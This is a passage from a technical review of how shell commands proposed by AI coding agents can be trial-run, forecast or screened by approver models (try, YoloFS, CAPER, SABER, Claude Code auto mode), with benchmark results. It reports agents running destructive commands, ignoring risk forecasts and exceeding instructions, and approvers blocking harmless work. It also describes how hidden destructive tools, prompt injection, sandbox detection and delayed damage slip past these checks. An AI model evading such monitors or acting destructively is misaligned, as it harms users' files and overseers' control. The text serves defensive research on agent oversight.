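A command may also fail in a trial run if it needs a device that the sandbox doesn't provide. try provides a few simple devices, such as the source of random numbers, and a new version of `/proc`, a pseudo-filesystem through which programs read information about running processes. hS doesn't support graphics processors, because their drivers create lasting state outside the filesystem. Liargkovas and colleagues also exclude scripts whose results depend on the time.

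Hard links cause a subtler error. If a command writes to `copy.txt`, a hard link to `notes.txt`, OverlayFS by default copies only `copy.txt` to the upper layer and breaks the link, so the list leaves out `notes.txt`. Committing the captured file would then leave the two names with different contents, whereas after a normal run both would have the new contents.

Other programs may also change the live files during the trial. Brown warns that the overlay's behaviour is then "undefined", although it will not crash. Such changes could be common on a developer's machine, where an editor and several agents may be saving files at once.

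All three tools run only on Linux, so none of them could have captured the deletion of 48,000 files on Windows in September 2026. Before the command ran, the developer needed to see a list of 48,218 deletions in the live project.

### Reviewing and committing a long list

A complete list of effects can be too long to read. ecosyste.ms' *try*, a copy of the project's README, gives an example in which installing the Rust programming language puts 1.2 GB of files in the upper layer. An unwanted change to `.bashrc`, the file of commands that Bash runs when it starts, would be one line in a very long list.

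try can filter the list by path. A separate module sends the list to a language model, which summarises the changes in order of importance and points out any in sensitive directories. This is convenient, but the summary can omit an effect that try captured correctly, so the user is again relying on a model's judgement.

Users seem to judge a trial run partly by how many files changed and where. Lamprou and colleagues report that people often discarded the results when a command wrote outside the expected directory or changed more files than expected, as when `chmod +x *` made every file in a directory executable. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from colleagues and students, but a program can easily check for both signs.

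A user who commits only some of the listed changes can leave the files in a state that no command would have produced. If the user accepts a new file but rejects the new directory that contains it, try has nowhere to put the file and prints a warning. If the user accepts a changed Makefile but rejects a source file that the Makefile now needs, the project no longer compiles, but try presumably prints no warning because it can apply each accepted change without an error. The captured changes stay on the disk, so the user can choose again.

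### Why a trial run is no defence against hostile code

Lamprou and colleagues designed try to handle everyday mistakes and accidents, and they explicitly exclude malicious programs written to get around it. In the README reproduced on ecosyste.ms, the developers call try a prototype and "not a full sandbox", and they warn people not to use it for commands they don't already trust.

A trial run executes the code before anyone has seen its effects. Under the default settings, the code can read the user's files and use the network. If it sends a password to another computer, discarding every file change afterwards cannot undo the leak. The list of file changes might even be empty, as it would be for Wu and colleagues' dependency-checking script.

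try's options can prevent particular leaks if the user knows what to protect. In the tests with harmful Git hooks, the injected code tried to copy `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, into the project's README. It failed because the researchers had told try in advance to hide that file. They would have had to name any other sensitive file in the same way.

The namespaces are also a weaker barrier than a separate computer, because the command shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. hS also assumes that programs do not deliberately try to escape. YoloFS protects secrets better because it can stop a command before the command reads a file, and its kernel code rejects any attempt by the agent to change the rules. But its rules apply only to files, and Zhong and colleagues leave network services and other interfaces to separate tools.

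## Can a language model foretell what a command will do?

A trial run shows what a command changes by executing it, so it is unsuitable for code that may be hostile. A language model can predict a command's effects without running it. The model is given the command and some of the system state, and generates the likely output or changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model in this role a text world model, meaning one that takes a state and a proposed action and predicts a written description of the state that would follow. The prompt is the model's only source of information about the particular machine, so any details the prompt leaves out have to be guessed.

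### ToolEmu

Ruan, Dong and colleagues used this idea to test agents in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). Connecting an agent to real bank accounts, mailboxes and terminals takes a lot of work, and its mistakes there could do real harm, so ToolEmu, their system, had GPT-4 imitate the tools. When the agent issued a terminal command, GPT-4 wrote a plausible result based on the tool's description and the session so far. A language model then checked the session for harm. By its assessment, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time over 144 test cases.

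Human annotators checked the sessions for results that a real tool would not have produced, and judged the agents' behaviour themselves. They concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu had identified would also be failures in the real world. The researchers tried to reproduce seven severe terminal failures in a real Bash shell and succeeded with six. This took eight hours, compared with less than 15 minutes in ToolEmu.

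Nearly a third of the failures ToolEmu reported were therefore false alarms, which is acceptable in a tool whose findings people will check anyway. But ToolEmu's task was also easier than predicting a command's effects for an approver. GPT-4 could invent any realistic files for the imaginary machine, while an approver needs to know about the files that are really there.

### Predicting what the terminal prints

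By 2026, researchers were training models specifically for this kind of prediction. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, describe two such models from Alibaba's Qwen team, published in June. They learned from more than ten million recorded sessions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals. To predict a terminal's output, the model receives:

- instructions to reproduce the exact text a real terminal would show
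- where available, a snapshot of the machine at the start, with its operating system, installed packages, free disk space and working directory
- a few example commands with their output
- the session so far
- the new keystrokes

The model reasons in writing before it answers. In one case, it had to predict the result of a command that used `curl -s` to request data from a local server and piped the output to a Python formatting tool. The model worked out that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started, `curl` would print nothing, and the Python tool would fail with a particular error. In another case, it counted the characters in a file shown earlier in the session and correctly predicted that `wc -c` would print 53.

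To measure accuracy, Zuo and colleagues built 2,170 test cases from real sessions they had recorded. About 16% of the cases came from terminals. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and scored it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with the session, realism and completeness. The researchers converted the average to a 100-point scale. They also tested separately whether a model predicts errors correctly and keeps track of earlier changes, scoring these tests mainly with programs.

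| Model | Terminal score | Errors predicted correctly | Earlier changes tracked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (larger model) | 57.73 | 77.7% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.51 | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5, before this training | 55.30 | 65.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 88.7% | 53.7% |

The special training helped, but a general-purpose model still scored higher on terminals. The last column matters most for predicting effects. It covers cases such as a command that writes a file and a later one that reads it, which a model can pass only if it has tracked what the first command did. Even the best model in the table failed more than 40% of these tests, although the researchers had chosen cases in which the session largely determined the answer. Newer models would probably do better.

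The terminal score, which is not the percentage of correct predictions, is lenient in a way that matters to an approver. Because the model can't see the real machine, the judge's instructions require an exact match only where the session determines the answer, as when a command prints a file written earlier. Predictions about anything that was already on the machine only have to be plausible, so a model asked to predict `ls` in an existing directory can make up reasonable filenames without losing points.

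That is sensible for a simulator meant for training agents, one of its main intended uses. But the cleanup command `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*` deletes `invoice.tmpl` only because that file happens to be in `build`. A prediction based on a typical build directory would probably leave it out, and under these rules the judge would not penalise the omission.

### Predicting how a program will end

A narrower task allows much higher accuracy. Agents that do machine-learning research write programs that may train for hours, so a good forecast can save a lot of computing time. For *MLE-World* (October 2026), Ko, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on 497,056 logged runs of such programs. The model receives the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts the type of error, if any, the terminal output, the program's score on validation data, and whether the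 program will write a submission file.

On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output in 77.9% of cases, as judged by a language model that agreed with human judgements 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training, scored 41.1%. Copying the output of the most similar program in the training data scored only 28.0%, so MLE-World had learned more than how to look up a similar case.

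On three tasks that were not in its training data, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. Much of its advantage therefore comes from having trained on the particular task. It predicted every syntax error, because those are visible in the program's text, and was worst at predicting timeouts, which depend on how long the program takes to run.

### Correct output, wrong effects

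Predicting that a program will write its submission file means predicting a file effect, but MLE-World's main accuracy figures don't include this prediction. Like Qwen-AgentWorld's figures, they mostly cover predictions of what a program prints.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, point out that a command's output may not show what the command changed. Deleting `report.txt` may print nothing informative, but a later `cat report.txt` has to fail.

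When OUT is set to `build`, a model that correctly predicts that the cleanup command will print nothing gets full marks, whether it predicts four deletions or none. Conversely, a model might get the wording of a compiler's warnings wrong but correctly name every file that `make` will create.

Records of agents' sessions also often omit which files a command changed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the description of a shell tool that returns the exit code and the printed text but does not track which files the command touched. According to the description, the agent should run `git status` or `git diff` afterwards if it needs to know. A model trained on such records can learn about a command's file changes only if a later command reveals them.

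The obvious alternative is to ask the model for only the changes. Li and colleagues distinguish models that predict the complete next state from models that predict only the difference. An effect set is mostly such a difference, though it can also include reads. Developers of web agents often prefer to predict differences because a page can be thousands of tokens long and a click changes only a few elements. The same reasoning applies to a disk with a million files. But in one comparison Li and colleagues describe, predictions of differences got worse faster than other formats when researchers used them to plan further ahead.

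Long and colleagues built a system, Trace2Env, that predicts an action's output separately from its changes to the environment. It first extracts rules about the environment from recorded sessions. For each new action, a model uses these rules to propose an output and a list of changes. A program tests the changes on a copy of the recorded state before accepting them. If a file is missing from that record, the system treats its existence as unknown instead of assuming that it doesn't exist. A predictor of shell effects would need to do the same, since most of the disk will never appear in its prompt.

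In the researchers' tests, predictions of output improved, and agents' actions in two simulated text games worked more often when replayed in the real games. These measures reflect the accuracy of predicted changes indirectly, but they don't compare the predicted list with the changes that occurred, so they give no precision or recall for effects.

### Forecasts as a safety check

An incomplete forecast could still be useful to an agent. One experiment compares predicted with observed effects for a single approver, while two studies from November 2026 examine how forecasts influence an agent's own decisions. Neither of these two studies focuses on shell commands, so their results apply to shell commands only by analogy.

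*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without an external forecast. In the second, it could ask a model to predict an action's consequences but was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a program checked each eligible action against a forecast and blocked it if the predicted risk was too high, and the agent had to propose another. The same language model normally served as both agent and predictor.

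One set of tests consisted of digital office tasks with rules about which tools and information the agent could use. The table gives scores out of 100 for following those rules and for completing the tasks.

| Agent's model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
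| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts lowered two models' scores and raised the other two's. Enforced forecasts improved safety for all four, a better result than the paper's title suggests, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. The smallest differences may be noise, since Qwen's score without a forecast ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three baselines.

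The other set of tests used simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan without getting a shock. Enforcement raised the share of these tasks confirmed as successful and safe by 12.6 percentage points for Gemini, but lowered it by 0.6 to 7.1 points for the other three models. Enforcement also used about three times as many tokens as acting without a forecast in the household tasks, and more than six times as many in the office tasks.

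When forecasts were optional, the agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of the office tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but they corrected unsafe actions only 0% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Some treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what they had already prepared. One agent asked about a compliance report, received a risk score of 0, and filed the report. The evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

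Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by replacing the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist without a meaningful prediction. But the test removed only the explanation, the advice and the numerical score. It kept the judgement of whether the action was risky, so the check could still block the right actions.

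Reversing that judgement as well gave Qwen a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. If the check blocks almost everything an agent tries to do, the agent will break few rules, which is a good reason to always report safety scores with completion scores.

### An agent's forecast of its own action

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested more precisely what a forecast adds to a decision. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has to find and move household objects. In each of 1,590 situations, a model rated four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. A planning program had calculated which action was best. The researchers varied only the note attached to each action.

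| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| the model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| own forecasts, swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| the true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The figures are percentages of correct choices. The models clearly used the notes, because true results raised their accuracy and swapped forecasts lowered it. But their own forecasts helped no more than neutral text did.

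In one situation, Llama's agent was standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Llama predicted that if the agent went to the same garbage can again, it would arrive and see the CD. The real game would have returned "Nothing happens." This prediction raised the rating of the useless action above that of the correct one. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but the impossible actions they correctly predicted would fail were mostly ones they had already rated lowest without a forecast.

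This result is worrying for an agent that checks its own deletions. If the agent in the August 2026 backup accident had forecast the effect of its `rm -rf` command, it would presumably have predicted that the command would remove a misplaced backup.

Over whole games, Qwen's own forecasts did help, raising its success rate on 134 new games from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as when it was given the true results (88.8%). Most of the imagined details were wrong. When Qwen followed a forecast that an object would be in a particular place, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what Qwen had last seen at each location raised success to 87.3%, so much of the benefit came from putting old information next to the relevant choice.

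Forecasts raised Gemma's success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but that was still slightly below the 77.6% it achieved by taking its preferred action without rating alternatives.

### When a forecast adds something

The clearest gains come from forecasts that contain information the decision-maker lacks. In Chen and Chen's experiment, Llama's accuracy rose 5.0 points when it received forecasts written by the stronger Qwen model, while Llama's forecasts made both larger models worse. MLE-World's advantage came from half a million real runs that the agent using it had not seen. With its forecasts, a research agent's average position on competition leaderboards rose from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and 52nd, depending on how the agent used them.

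Training a model to forecast can also make it a better agent. After Zuo and colleagues gave a smaller Qwen model this training, it solved 39.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 33.3%. The predictions in its reasoning about what would happen next were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also gave their Qwen agent forecasts from Gemini and DeepSeek. Optional advice from either model lowered the agent's safety score, as its own advice had, while enforced checks raised it. In those tests, whether a check could block an action mattered more than which model wrote the forecast, so new information doesn't explain every result.

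For shell commands, a harness can often supply the missing information. If the prompt contains the value of OUT and a listing of `build`, the model only has to compare seven filenames with `*tmp*`. For `make clean`, the prompt would have to include the Makefile.

A wrong forecast also does more harm in a shell than in MLE-World's setting. Ko and colleagues had the agent trust confident predictions and run the program when confidence was low. This cut execution time by 30% to 40% with broadly similar results. A mistake there mostly wasted computing time, and real runs determined the final scores. An approver who is unsure about a deletion can't check it by running it on the live files, and would have to use a trial run or ask the user.

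## Does observing effects beat guessing them?

An approver can judge a command by its text, by a forecast of its effects or by the results of a trial run. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues compared all three, using the same language model as the approver each time, to test CAPER (from "Consequence-Aware Permission"). CAPER runs each of an agent's shell commands in a sandbox and shows the effects to the approver before the approver decides. The approver was far better at clearing harmless commands when it saw observed effects rather than predicted ones, but no better at catching harmful commands.

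### How CAPER handles a command

The agent works in a Docker container with the network switched off. Whenever it proposes a shell command, CAPER goes through five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container under system-call tracing, and holds back the output so that the agent can't see it yet.
3. It reduces the trace to a short effects report.
4. It gives the effects report to a language model, which allows or blocks the command.
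5. After an approval, it keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. After a block, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, so the effects that the approver saw are the ones that CAPER keeps.

A single command can produce tens of kilobytes of trace, mostly from routine activity such as loading libraries. CAPER records this activity once, when the container starts, and subtracts it from the trace. The effects report then lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, printed output, and reads of protected files such as credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. For output and connections, it also lists the files that the same process had read earlier, because the data may have come from them. The report is limited to 8 KB and includes counts of anything left out.

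For the dependency-checking script that read a credentials file, CAPER reduced 165 KB of trace to 3.4 KB. The effects report listed the read of `.env` and repeated attempts to contact three network addresses, and the approver blocked the command.

The approver also receives the user's request, the command and the conversation so far, including shortened output from earlier commands. It is instructed not to treat the lack of an observed connection as proof that the command is safe.

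### SABER

The first of the two test sets comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes 716 tasks in which an agent receives a reasonable-looking request in a project that contains some danger. In some tasks, a file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. In others, there is no attacker, but the agent can do the job recklessly, such as by resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, something in the project, such as a README, shows that the requested action would be unsafe. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only the shell.

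SABER's scoring uses rules to find harmful commands and changes, and a language model to find harm the rules miss. Wu and colleagues found that the rules flagged some harmless commands. For example, the rules classified `crontab -l`, which only lists scheduled jobs, as installing one. The researchers corrected such errors and scored every system with the revised rules.

CAPER did best under both the original and the revised scoring rules, and the revision lowered every system's harm rate, by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points. This matters because it is reasonable to be suspicious when researchers change the scoring of a test of their own system.

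However, the rates are not comparable with those in the original paper. Hu and colleagues found harm in 79.6% of runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, whereas Wu and colleagues found it in 52.7%. Hu and colleagues used different rules and excluded runs in which the agent made no progress or refused unnecessarily.

### A dangerous task and its harmless twin

Wu and colleagues built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects in which Zhong and colleagues had hidden destructive side effects. In each task, the user asks the agent to do a routine job by running a particular tool. The tool does the job, but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues kept the original four levels of concealment, which range from a readable script, through Makefiles, to a compiled program without source code. The set has 102 dangerous tasks.

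Each one has a harmless twin with the same request, command and other files. The only difference is that the twin's tool doesn't do the damage.

As with the two projects with different Makefiles, an approver that sees only the request and the command receives identical input for both twins, so apart from random variation it has to block both or neither. It can tell them apart only if it has information about what the tool does. Without that information, a stricter approver prevents more harm but also blocks more harmless commands.

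The design favours trial runs in some respects. All the harm is inside a tool that does the same thing every time, so a trial run always reveals it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither test set contains code that detects a sandbox or delays its damage. They also removed tasks in which the tool damaged files that the request itself dealt with, so the approver never has to decide whether the user wanted the damage. The 102 tasks come from only 13 projects, which limits their variety.

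### Harm and false blocks

The table shows the results with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are language models built to recognise unsafe requests or actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves commands instead of the user.

| Approval system | What the decision is based on | Harm on SABER | Harm on dangerous twins | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
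| None | – | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | command | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | request and command | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | request and command | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| TS-Guard | request, history and command | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | user's messages and agent's tool calls | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | file changes, judged by the agent itself | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
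| CAPER inside Claude Code | observed effects | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | observed effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approvers that relied on text could hardly distinguish dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. CARE, for example, blocked the harmful command in 2.0% of the dangerous tasks and the same command in 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAPER blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones.

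CARE did much better in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but the dangerous commands in those tests looked dangerous, unlike `make go` and `./tool`.

Auto mode shows the same contrast. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In Wu and colleagues' twin test, auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmful commands, but the researchers had set its classifier to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also CAPER's approver.

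According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier does not receive tool output, so hostile text in a file can't influence it. But if the agent reads a destructive script before running it, the classifier doesn't receive the script's contents either. Anthropic has since given it some information about the system state, such as which changes Git would discard if a command like `git reset --hard` ran.

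Better information about effects would not correct all of auto mode's errors. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond Claude's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

TS-Guard's 94.1% is odd because it is well above the rate with no approval. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands in the twin test but rarely the harmful one. Perhaps it stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them. Wu and colleagues don't explain the result.

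With YoloFS, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that somebody other than the agent should judge the effects before the system commits them.

That seems sensible, but the comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage. The researchers counted damage as harm if it was among the changes the agent would submit for review, although a user could normally reject those changes. They also reimplemented only the part of YoloFS that the agent sees, so nothing could stop a command from reading a secret. On SABER, the difference between YoloFS and no approval is small enough to be due to chance.

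In the twin test, CAPER also helped the agent complete more of the dangerous tasks without harm (60.8%, compared with 22.5% with YoloFS and 17.6% without approval). In one task, a compiled deployment tool also replaced the contents of `src/app.js` with a comment. The approver saw the changed lines, blocked the command and cited them as the reason. The agent then read the project's deployment script and copied the files itself.

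### Where the gains on SABER came from

Wu and colleagues calculated their SABER rates from the tasks on which every system they compared had a final verdict, about 580 of the 682. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| Type of harm | Tasks | No approval | CARE | Auto mode | CAPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files or data destroyed | 124 | 28 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Information leaked | 92 | 25 | 17 | 17 | 4 |
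| Code tampered with | 114 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 3 |
| Other | 250 | 42 | 33 | 32 | 16 |

CAPER prevented many more leaks and much more tampering than the text-based approvers, but barely more destruction. One likely reason is that destructive commands in SABER often name what they delete, so a trial run adds little information. The hard part in those cases is deciding whether the user would want the deletion.

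These counts may be unrepresentative because the comparison omits 37 of the 84 tasks about destroying files. Wu and colleagues don't say why those tasks lacked a verdict. Hu and colleagues mention that an agent's destructive actions can break the sandbox and end a run early, so the missing tasks could include some of the worst damage.

With CAPER, the agent caused harm less often on SABER but also finished less work. It safely completed 48.6% of tasks, down from 57.4% without approval, while justified refusals and pauses to ask the user rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. The share of tasks that ended neither safely nor in harm rose from about 14% to 25%. In these, the agent presumably failed or gave up without good reason.

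Some of CAPER's blocks were probably unnecessary. It blocked at least one command in 79% of the SABER tasks, although only 20% ended in harm without any approval. SABER has no harmless twins, so nobody can calculate CAPER's false-block rate on it. In the twin test, the 1.0% false-block rate counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, so it must have interfered with at least five harmless twins.

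### Predicted and observed effects with the same approver

The most informative experiment used the twin test and gave the same approver, GPT-5.6 Luna, different information. To predict a command's effects, the same model first read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep. It could not read compiled programs.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
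|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 17.6% (18 of 102) | 61.8% (63 of 102) |
| Dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% (4) | 61.8% (63) |
| Dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% (8) | 1.0% (1) |

With only the dialogue, the approver prevented much of the harm by treating nearly every command as suspicious. Its decisions seem to have depended partly on how a command looked. When it saw the command alone, it blocked every harmless use of `./run.sh` and `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 harmless uses of `make go`.

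Adding predictions reduced the number of harmful outcomes from 18 to 4, so they revealed damage hidden in the tools. But the approver blocked just as many harmless twins as before. These included all 24 compiled programs, which the predictor couldn't read, and 12 of the 26 readable scripts, where it could see everything the script did.

Wu and colleagues attribute this result to predictions leaving the approver uncertain. The approver is told to consider uncertainty in the evidence, so with different instructions it might have approved more of the harmless twins, though perhaps also allowed more harm. The researchers did not test this.

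Replacing the predictions with observations reduced the number of blocked twins from 63 to 1. This is by far the largest difference in the table, and chance can't explain it. Harm occurred in four fewer tasks with predictions, but that could easily be chance, since the researchers ran each task only once. On these tasks, predictions were about as good as observations at exposing damage, but only observations could convince the approver that there was none.

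A user would notice the difference quickly. An approver that blocks six out of ten harmless tools gets in the way of ordinary work.

The approver needed to see the changed lines as well as the names of the changed files. Without those lines, harmful outcomes rose from 8 to 14. Tasks with harmful overwriting rose from 3 to 10, while tasks with harmful deletions fell from 5 to 4. A list of paths and operations makes a deletion obvious, but it doesn't distinguish an overwritten source file from any other modified file.

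The approver did even better when it saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request. One dangerous task ended in harm, and the approver blocked none of the twins. It didn't need the request here because the user never wanted the damaged file deleted or overwritten. In real work, it would need the request to tell whether the user wanted a deletion.

Showing observed effects to a weaker approver model did not reduce harm. The number of harmless twins it blocked fell from 55 to 5, but harmful outcomes rose from 26 to 34. The evidence apparently made the model more likely to approve commands without making it better at detecting damage. Harmful outcomes rose from 2 to 8 of 26 for readable scripts but fell from 7 to 4 of 24 for compiled programs. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that an accurate list of effects will make a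 poor approver safe.

### A comparison on office tasks

The advantage of observing an action's effects also depends on how hard they are to infer from its text. In their study of forecasts as safety checks, Zhao and colleagues included a version that ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. The agent was again Qwen3.5-27B, working on the office tasks.

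| Check before each action | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Predicted consequences | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Observed consequences | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In this test, observing consequences worked no better than predicting them. One reason may be that the effects of calling an office tool, such as one that publishes a report, are largely clear from the call itself, so a trial run reveals little more. Zhao and colleagues also found that checking each action separately did not prevent later violations in the same task. The test included no harmless twins, so it could have missed the kind of improvement that was large in Wu and colleagues' results.

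### Delay and cost

CAPER's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command on SABER, about the same as an approver without the effects report (3.3 seconds). Taking the snapshot, tracing the command and scanning the files added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command. For a blocked command, the added time was about 1.5 seconds because CAPER had to restore the container. With about ten approvals per task, the agent waited roughly half a minute per task.

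Language model fees came to $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for an approver without evidence and $0.006 for the agent with no approver. Most of the extra cost comes from having a capable model judge every command. CARE costs almost nothing and takes milliseconds, and Qwen3Guard takes about 0.3 seconds on a local graphics processor.

These figures come from small projects, where the median command ran for less than a tenth of a second and changed very little on the disk. In a large project, snapshots and scans could take much longer. A trial run also has to finish, or reach its time limit, before the approver can judge it. If a ten-minute build deletes a source file in its last step, CAPER can restore the file, but the agent has lost ten minutes.

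## Which effects escape every method?

An approver can combine methods so that one catches effects that another misses. For example, a trial run shows what a compiled program did, and reading a script can reveal a branch that the trial run didn't take. Some effects are still hard to predict, usually because they depend on something that hasn't happened yet or because they happen on another computer.

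### Why no analyser can decide every case

Rice's theorem covers what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Deleting a particular file is such a behaviour if the final state of the files is part of the program's output.

A short argument shows why. Suppose somebody has written an analyser called `deletes`, which always finishes and always reports correctly whether a script will delete `notes.txt`. Somebody else then writes this script and saves it as `contrary.sh`:

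`if deletes contrary.sh; then echo "Nothing to do"; else rm notes.txt; fi`

Suppose an analyser could always correctly predict whether a script will delete a file. A script could then run the analyser on its own text, only print a message if the analyser predicts deletion, and delete the file if it doesn't. The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so no such analyser can exist.

The argument works only if the analyser has to answer yes or no. An analyser that can also answer "maybe" could give that answer for `contrary.sh` and still be right about `rm notes.txt` and `ls`. The theorem doesn't show how many real scripts need a "maybe". Despite this limit, SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs, and the one it missed depended on what the user wanted.

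A time limit also makes the question easier to answer. Running a script in a sandbox for ten minutes shows whether it deletes `notes.txt` within that time from a given starting state. CAPER, Wu and colleagues' system, sets a time limit for each command and records in its effects report whether the command finished or ran out of time. Running out of time is another kind of "maybe", because the script could have deleted the file in its next step.

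Liargkovas and colleagues accepted a similar limit when they checked the scheduling rules of hS, their tool for running commands early. They used Alloy, which searches all cases up to a fixed size, to check that hS never gets stuck and always commits results in the right order. The check covered a limited number of files and commands and assumed that every command eventually finishes.

### Files that change after the forecast

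A forecast applies to the system state when it was made. For example, at noon an approver reviews the cleanup command `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*`, with OUT set to `build`, lists the directory, and correctly forecasts four deletions. At 12:10, a colleague saves `contract.tmpl` there. The command deletes five files when it runs at 12:30, so the forecast's recall has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

A trial run at noon doesn't help if the harness discards the result and runs the command again at 12:30, because the shell will expand the wildcard again and find the new file. If the harness keeps the result, as CAPER does, and applies the captured changes, it deletes only the four files that the user approved.

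A kept result can also be out of date, for example if the colleague has edited a file that the command read. hS's conflict check would not detect this, because it compares a command's reads only with what earlier commands in the same script wrote. A harness would also have to watch for changes by every other program.

That check has to cover more than the files themselves, because renaming a directory or redirecting a symbolic link changes where every path through it leads. hS therefore counts each file access as a read of all the directories above the file, and counts following a link as a read of the link. But it identifies files by their paths, so it can miss a change that an earlier command made through a hard link.

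How often early results go out of date depends on the work. In Liargkovas and colleagues' tests, the share of execution time that hS wasted on runs with outdated results ranged from 0 to 39%. In two of the high-waste benchmarks, commands wrote files only at the end, so hS detected the conflict late.

An early run may also start from a combination of files that would never exist in a normal run. Liargkovas and colleagues warn that the command could then crash, loop or print huge amounts of output. They suggest limiting its time, memory and output.

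### Clocks, chance and concurrent processes

Some commands can have different effects even if no file has changed. This one deletes the current day's log:

`rm "log-$(date +%F).txt"`

Suppose a command deletes the log file named for the current date. In a trial run just before midnight on 5 December 2026, the command deletes `log-2026-12-05.txt`. If it runs again a few minutes later, it deletes `log-2026-12-06.txt`, if that file exists.

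Random effects are harder to predict than those that depend on the time. The command `rm "$(ls | shuf -n 1)"` deletes one file at random. In a directory of ten files, a forecast that names one file is right one time in ten. A forecast that names all ten has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1. The must set is empty because no particular file is certain to be deleted. Listing the directory more carefully doesn't improve any of these results.

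Keeping the trial's result solves both problems for a single run, because the trial has already picked the date or the file. But the trial doesn't justify a permanent rule to allow the command. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPER's report describes only one execution, and that a program that depends on time or chance may behave differently next time. Hostile code may also behave differently when observed.

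Processes that run at the same time can affect each other's results:

`cp draft.txt out.txt & cp final.txt out.txt & wait`

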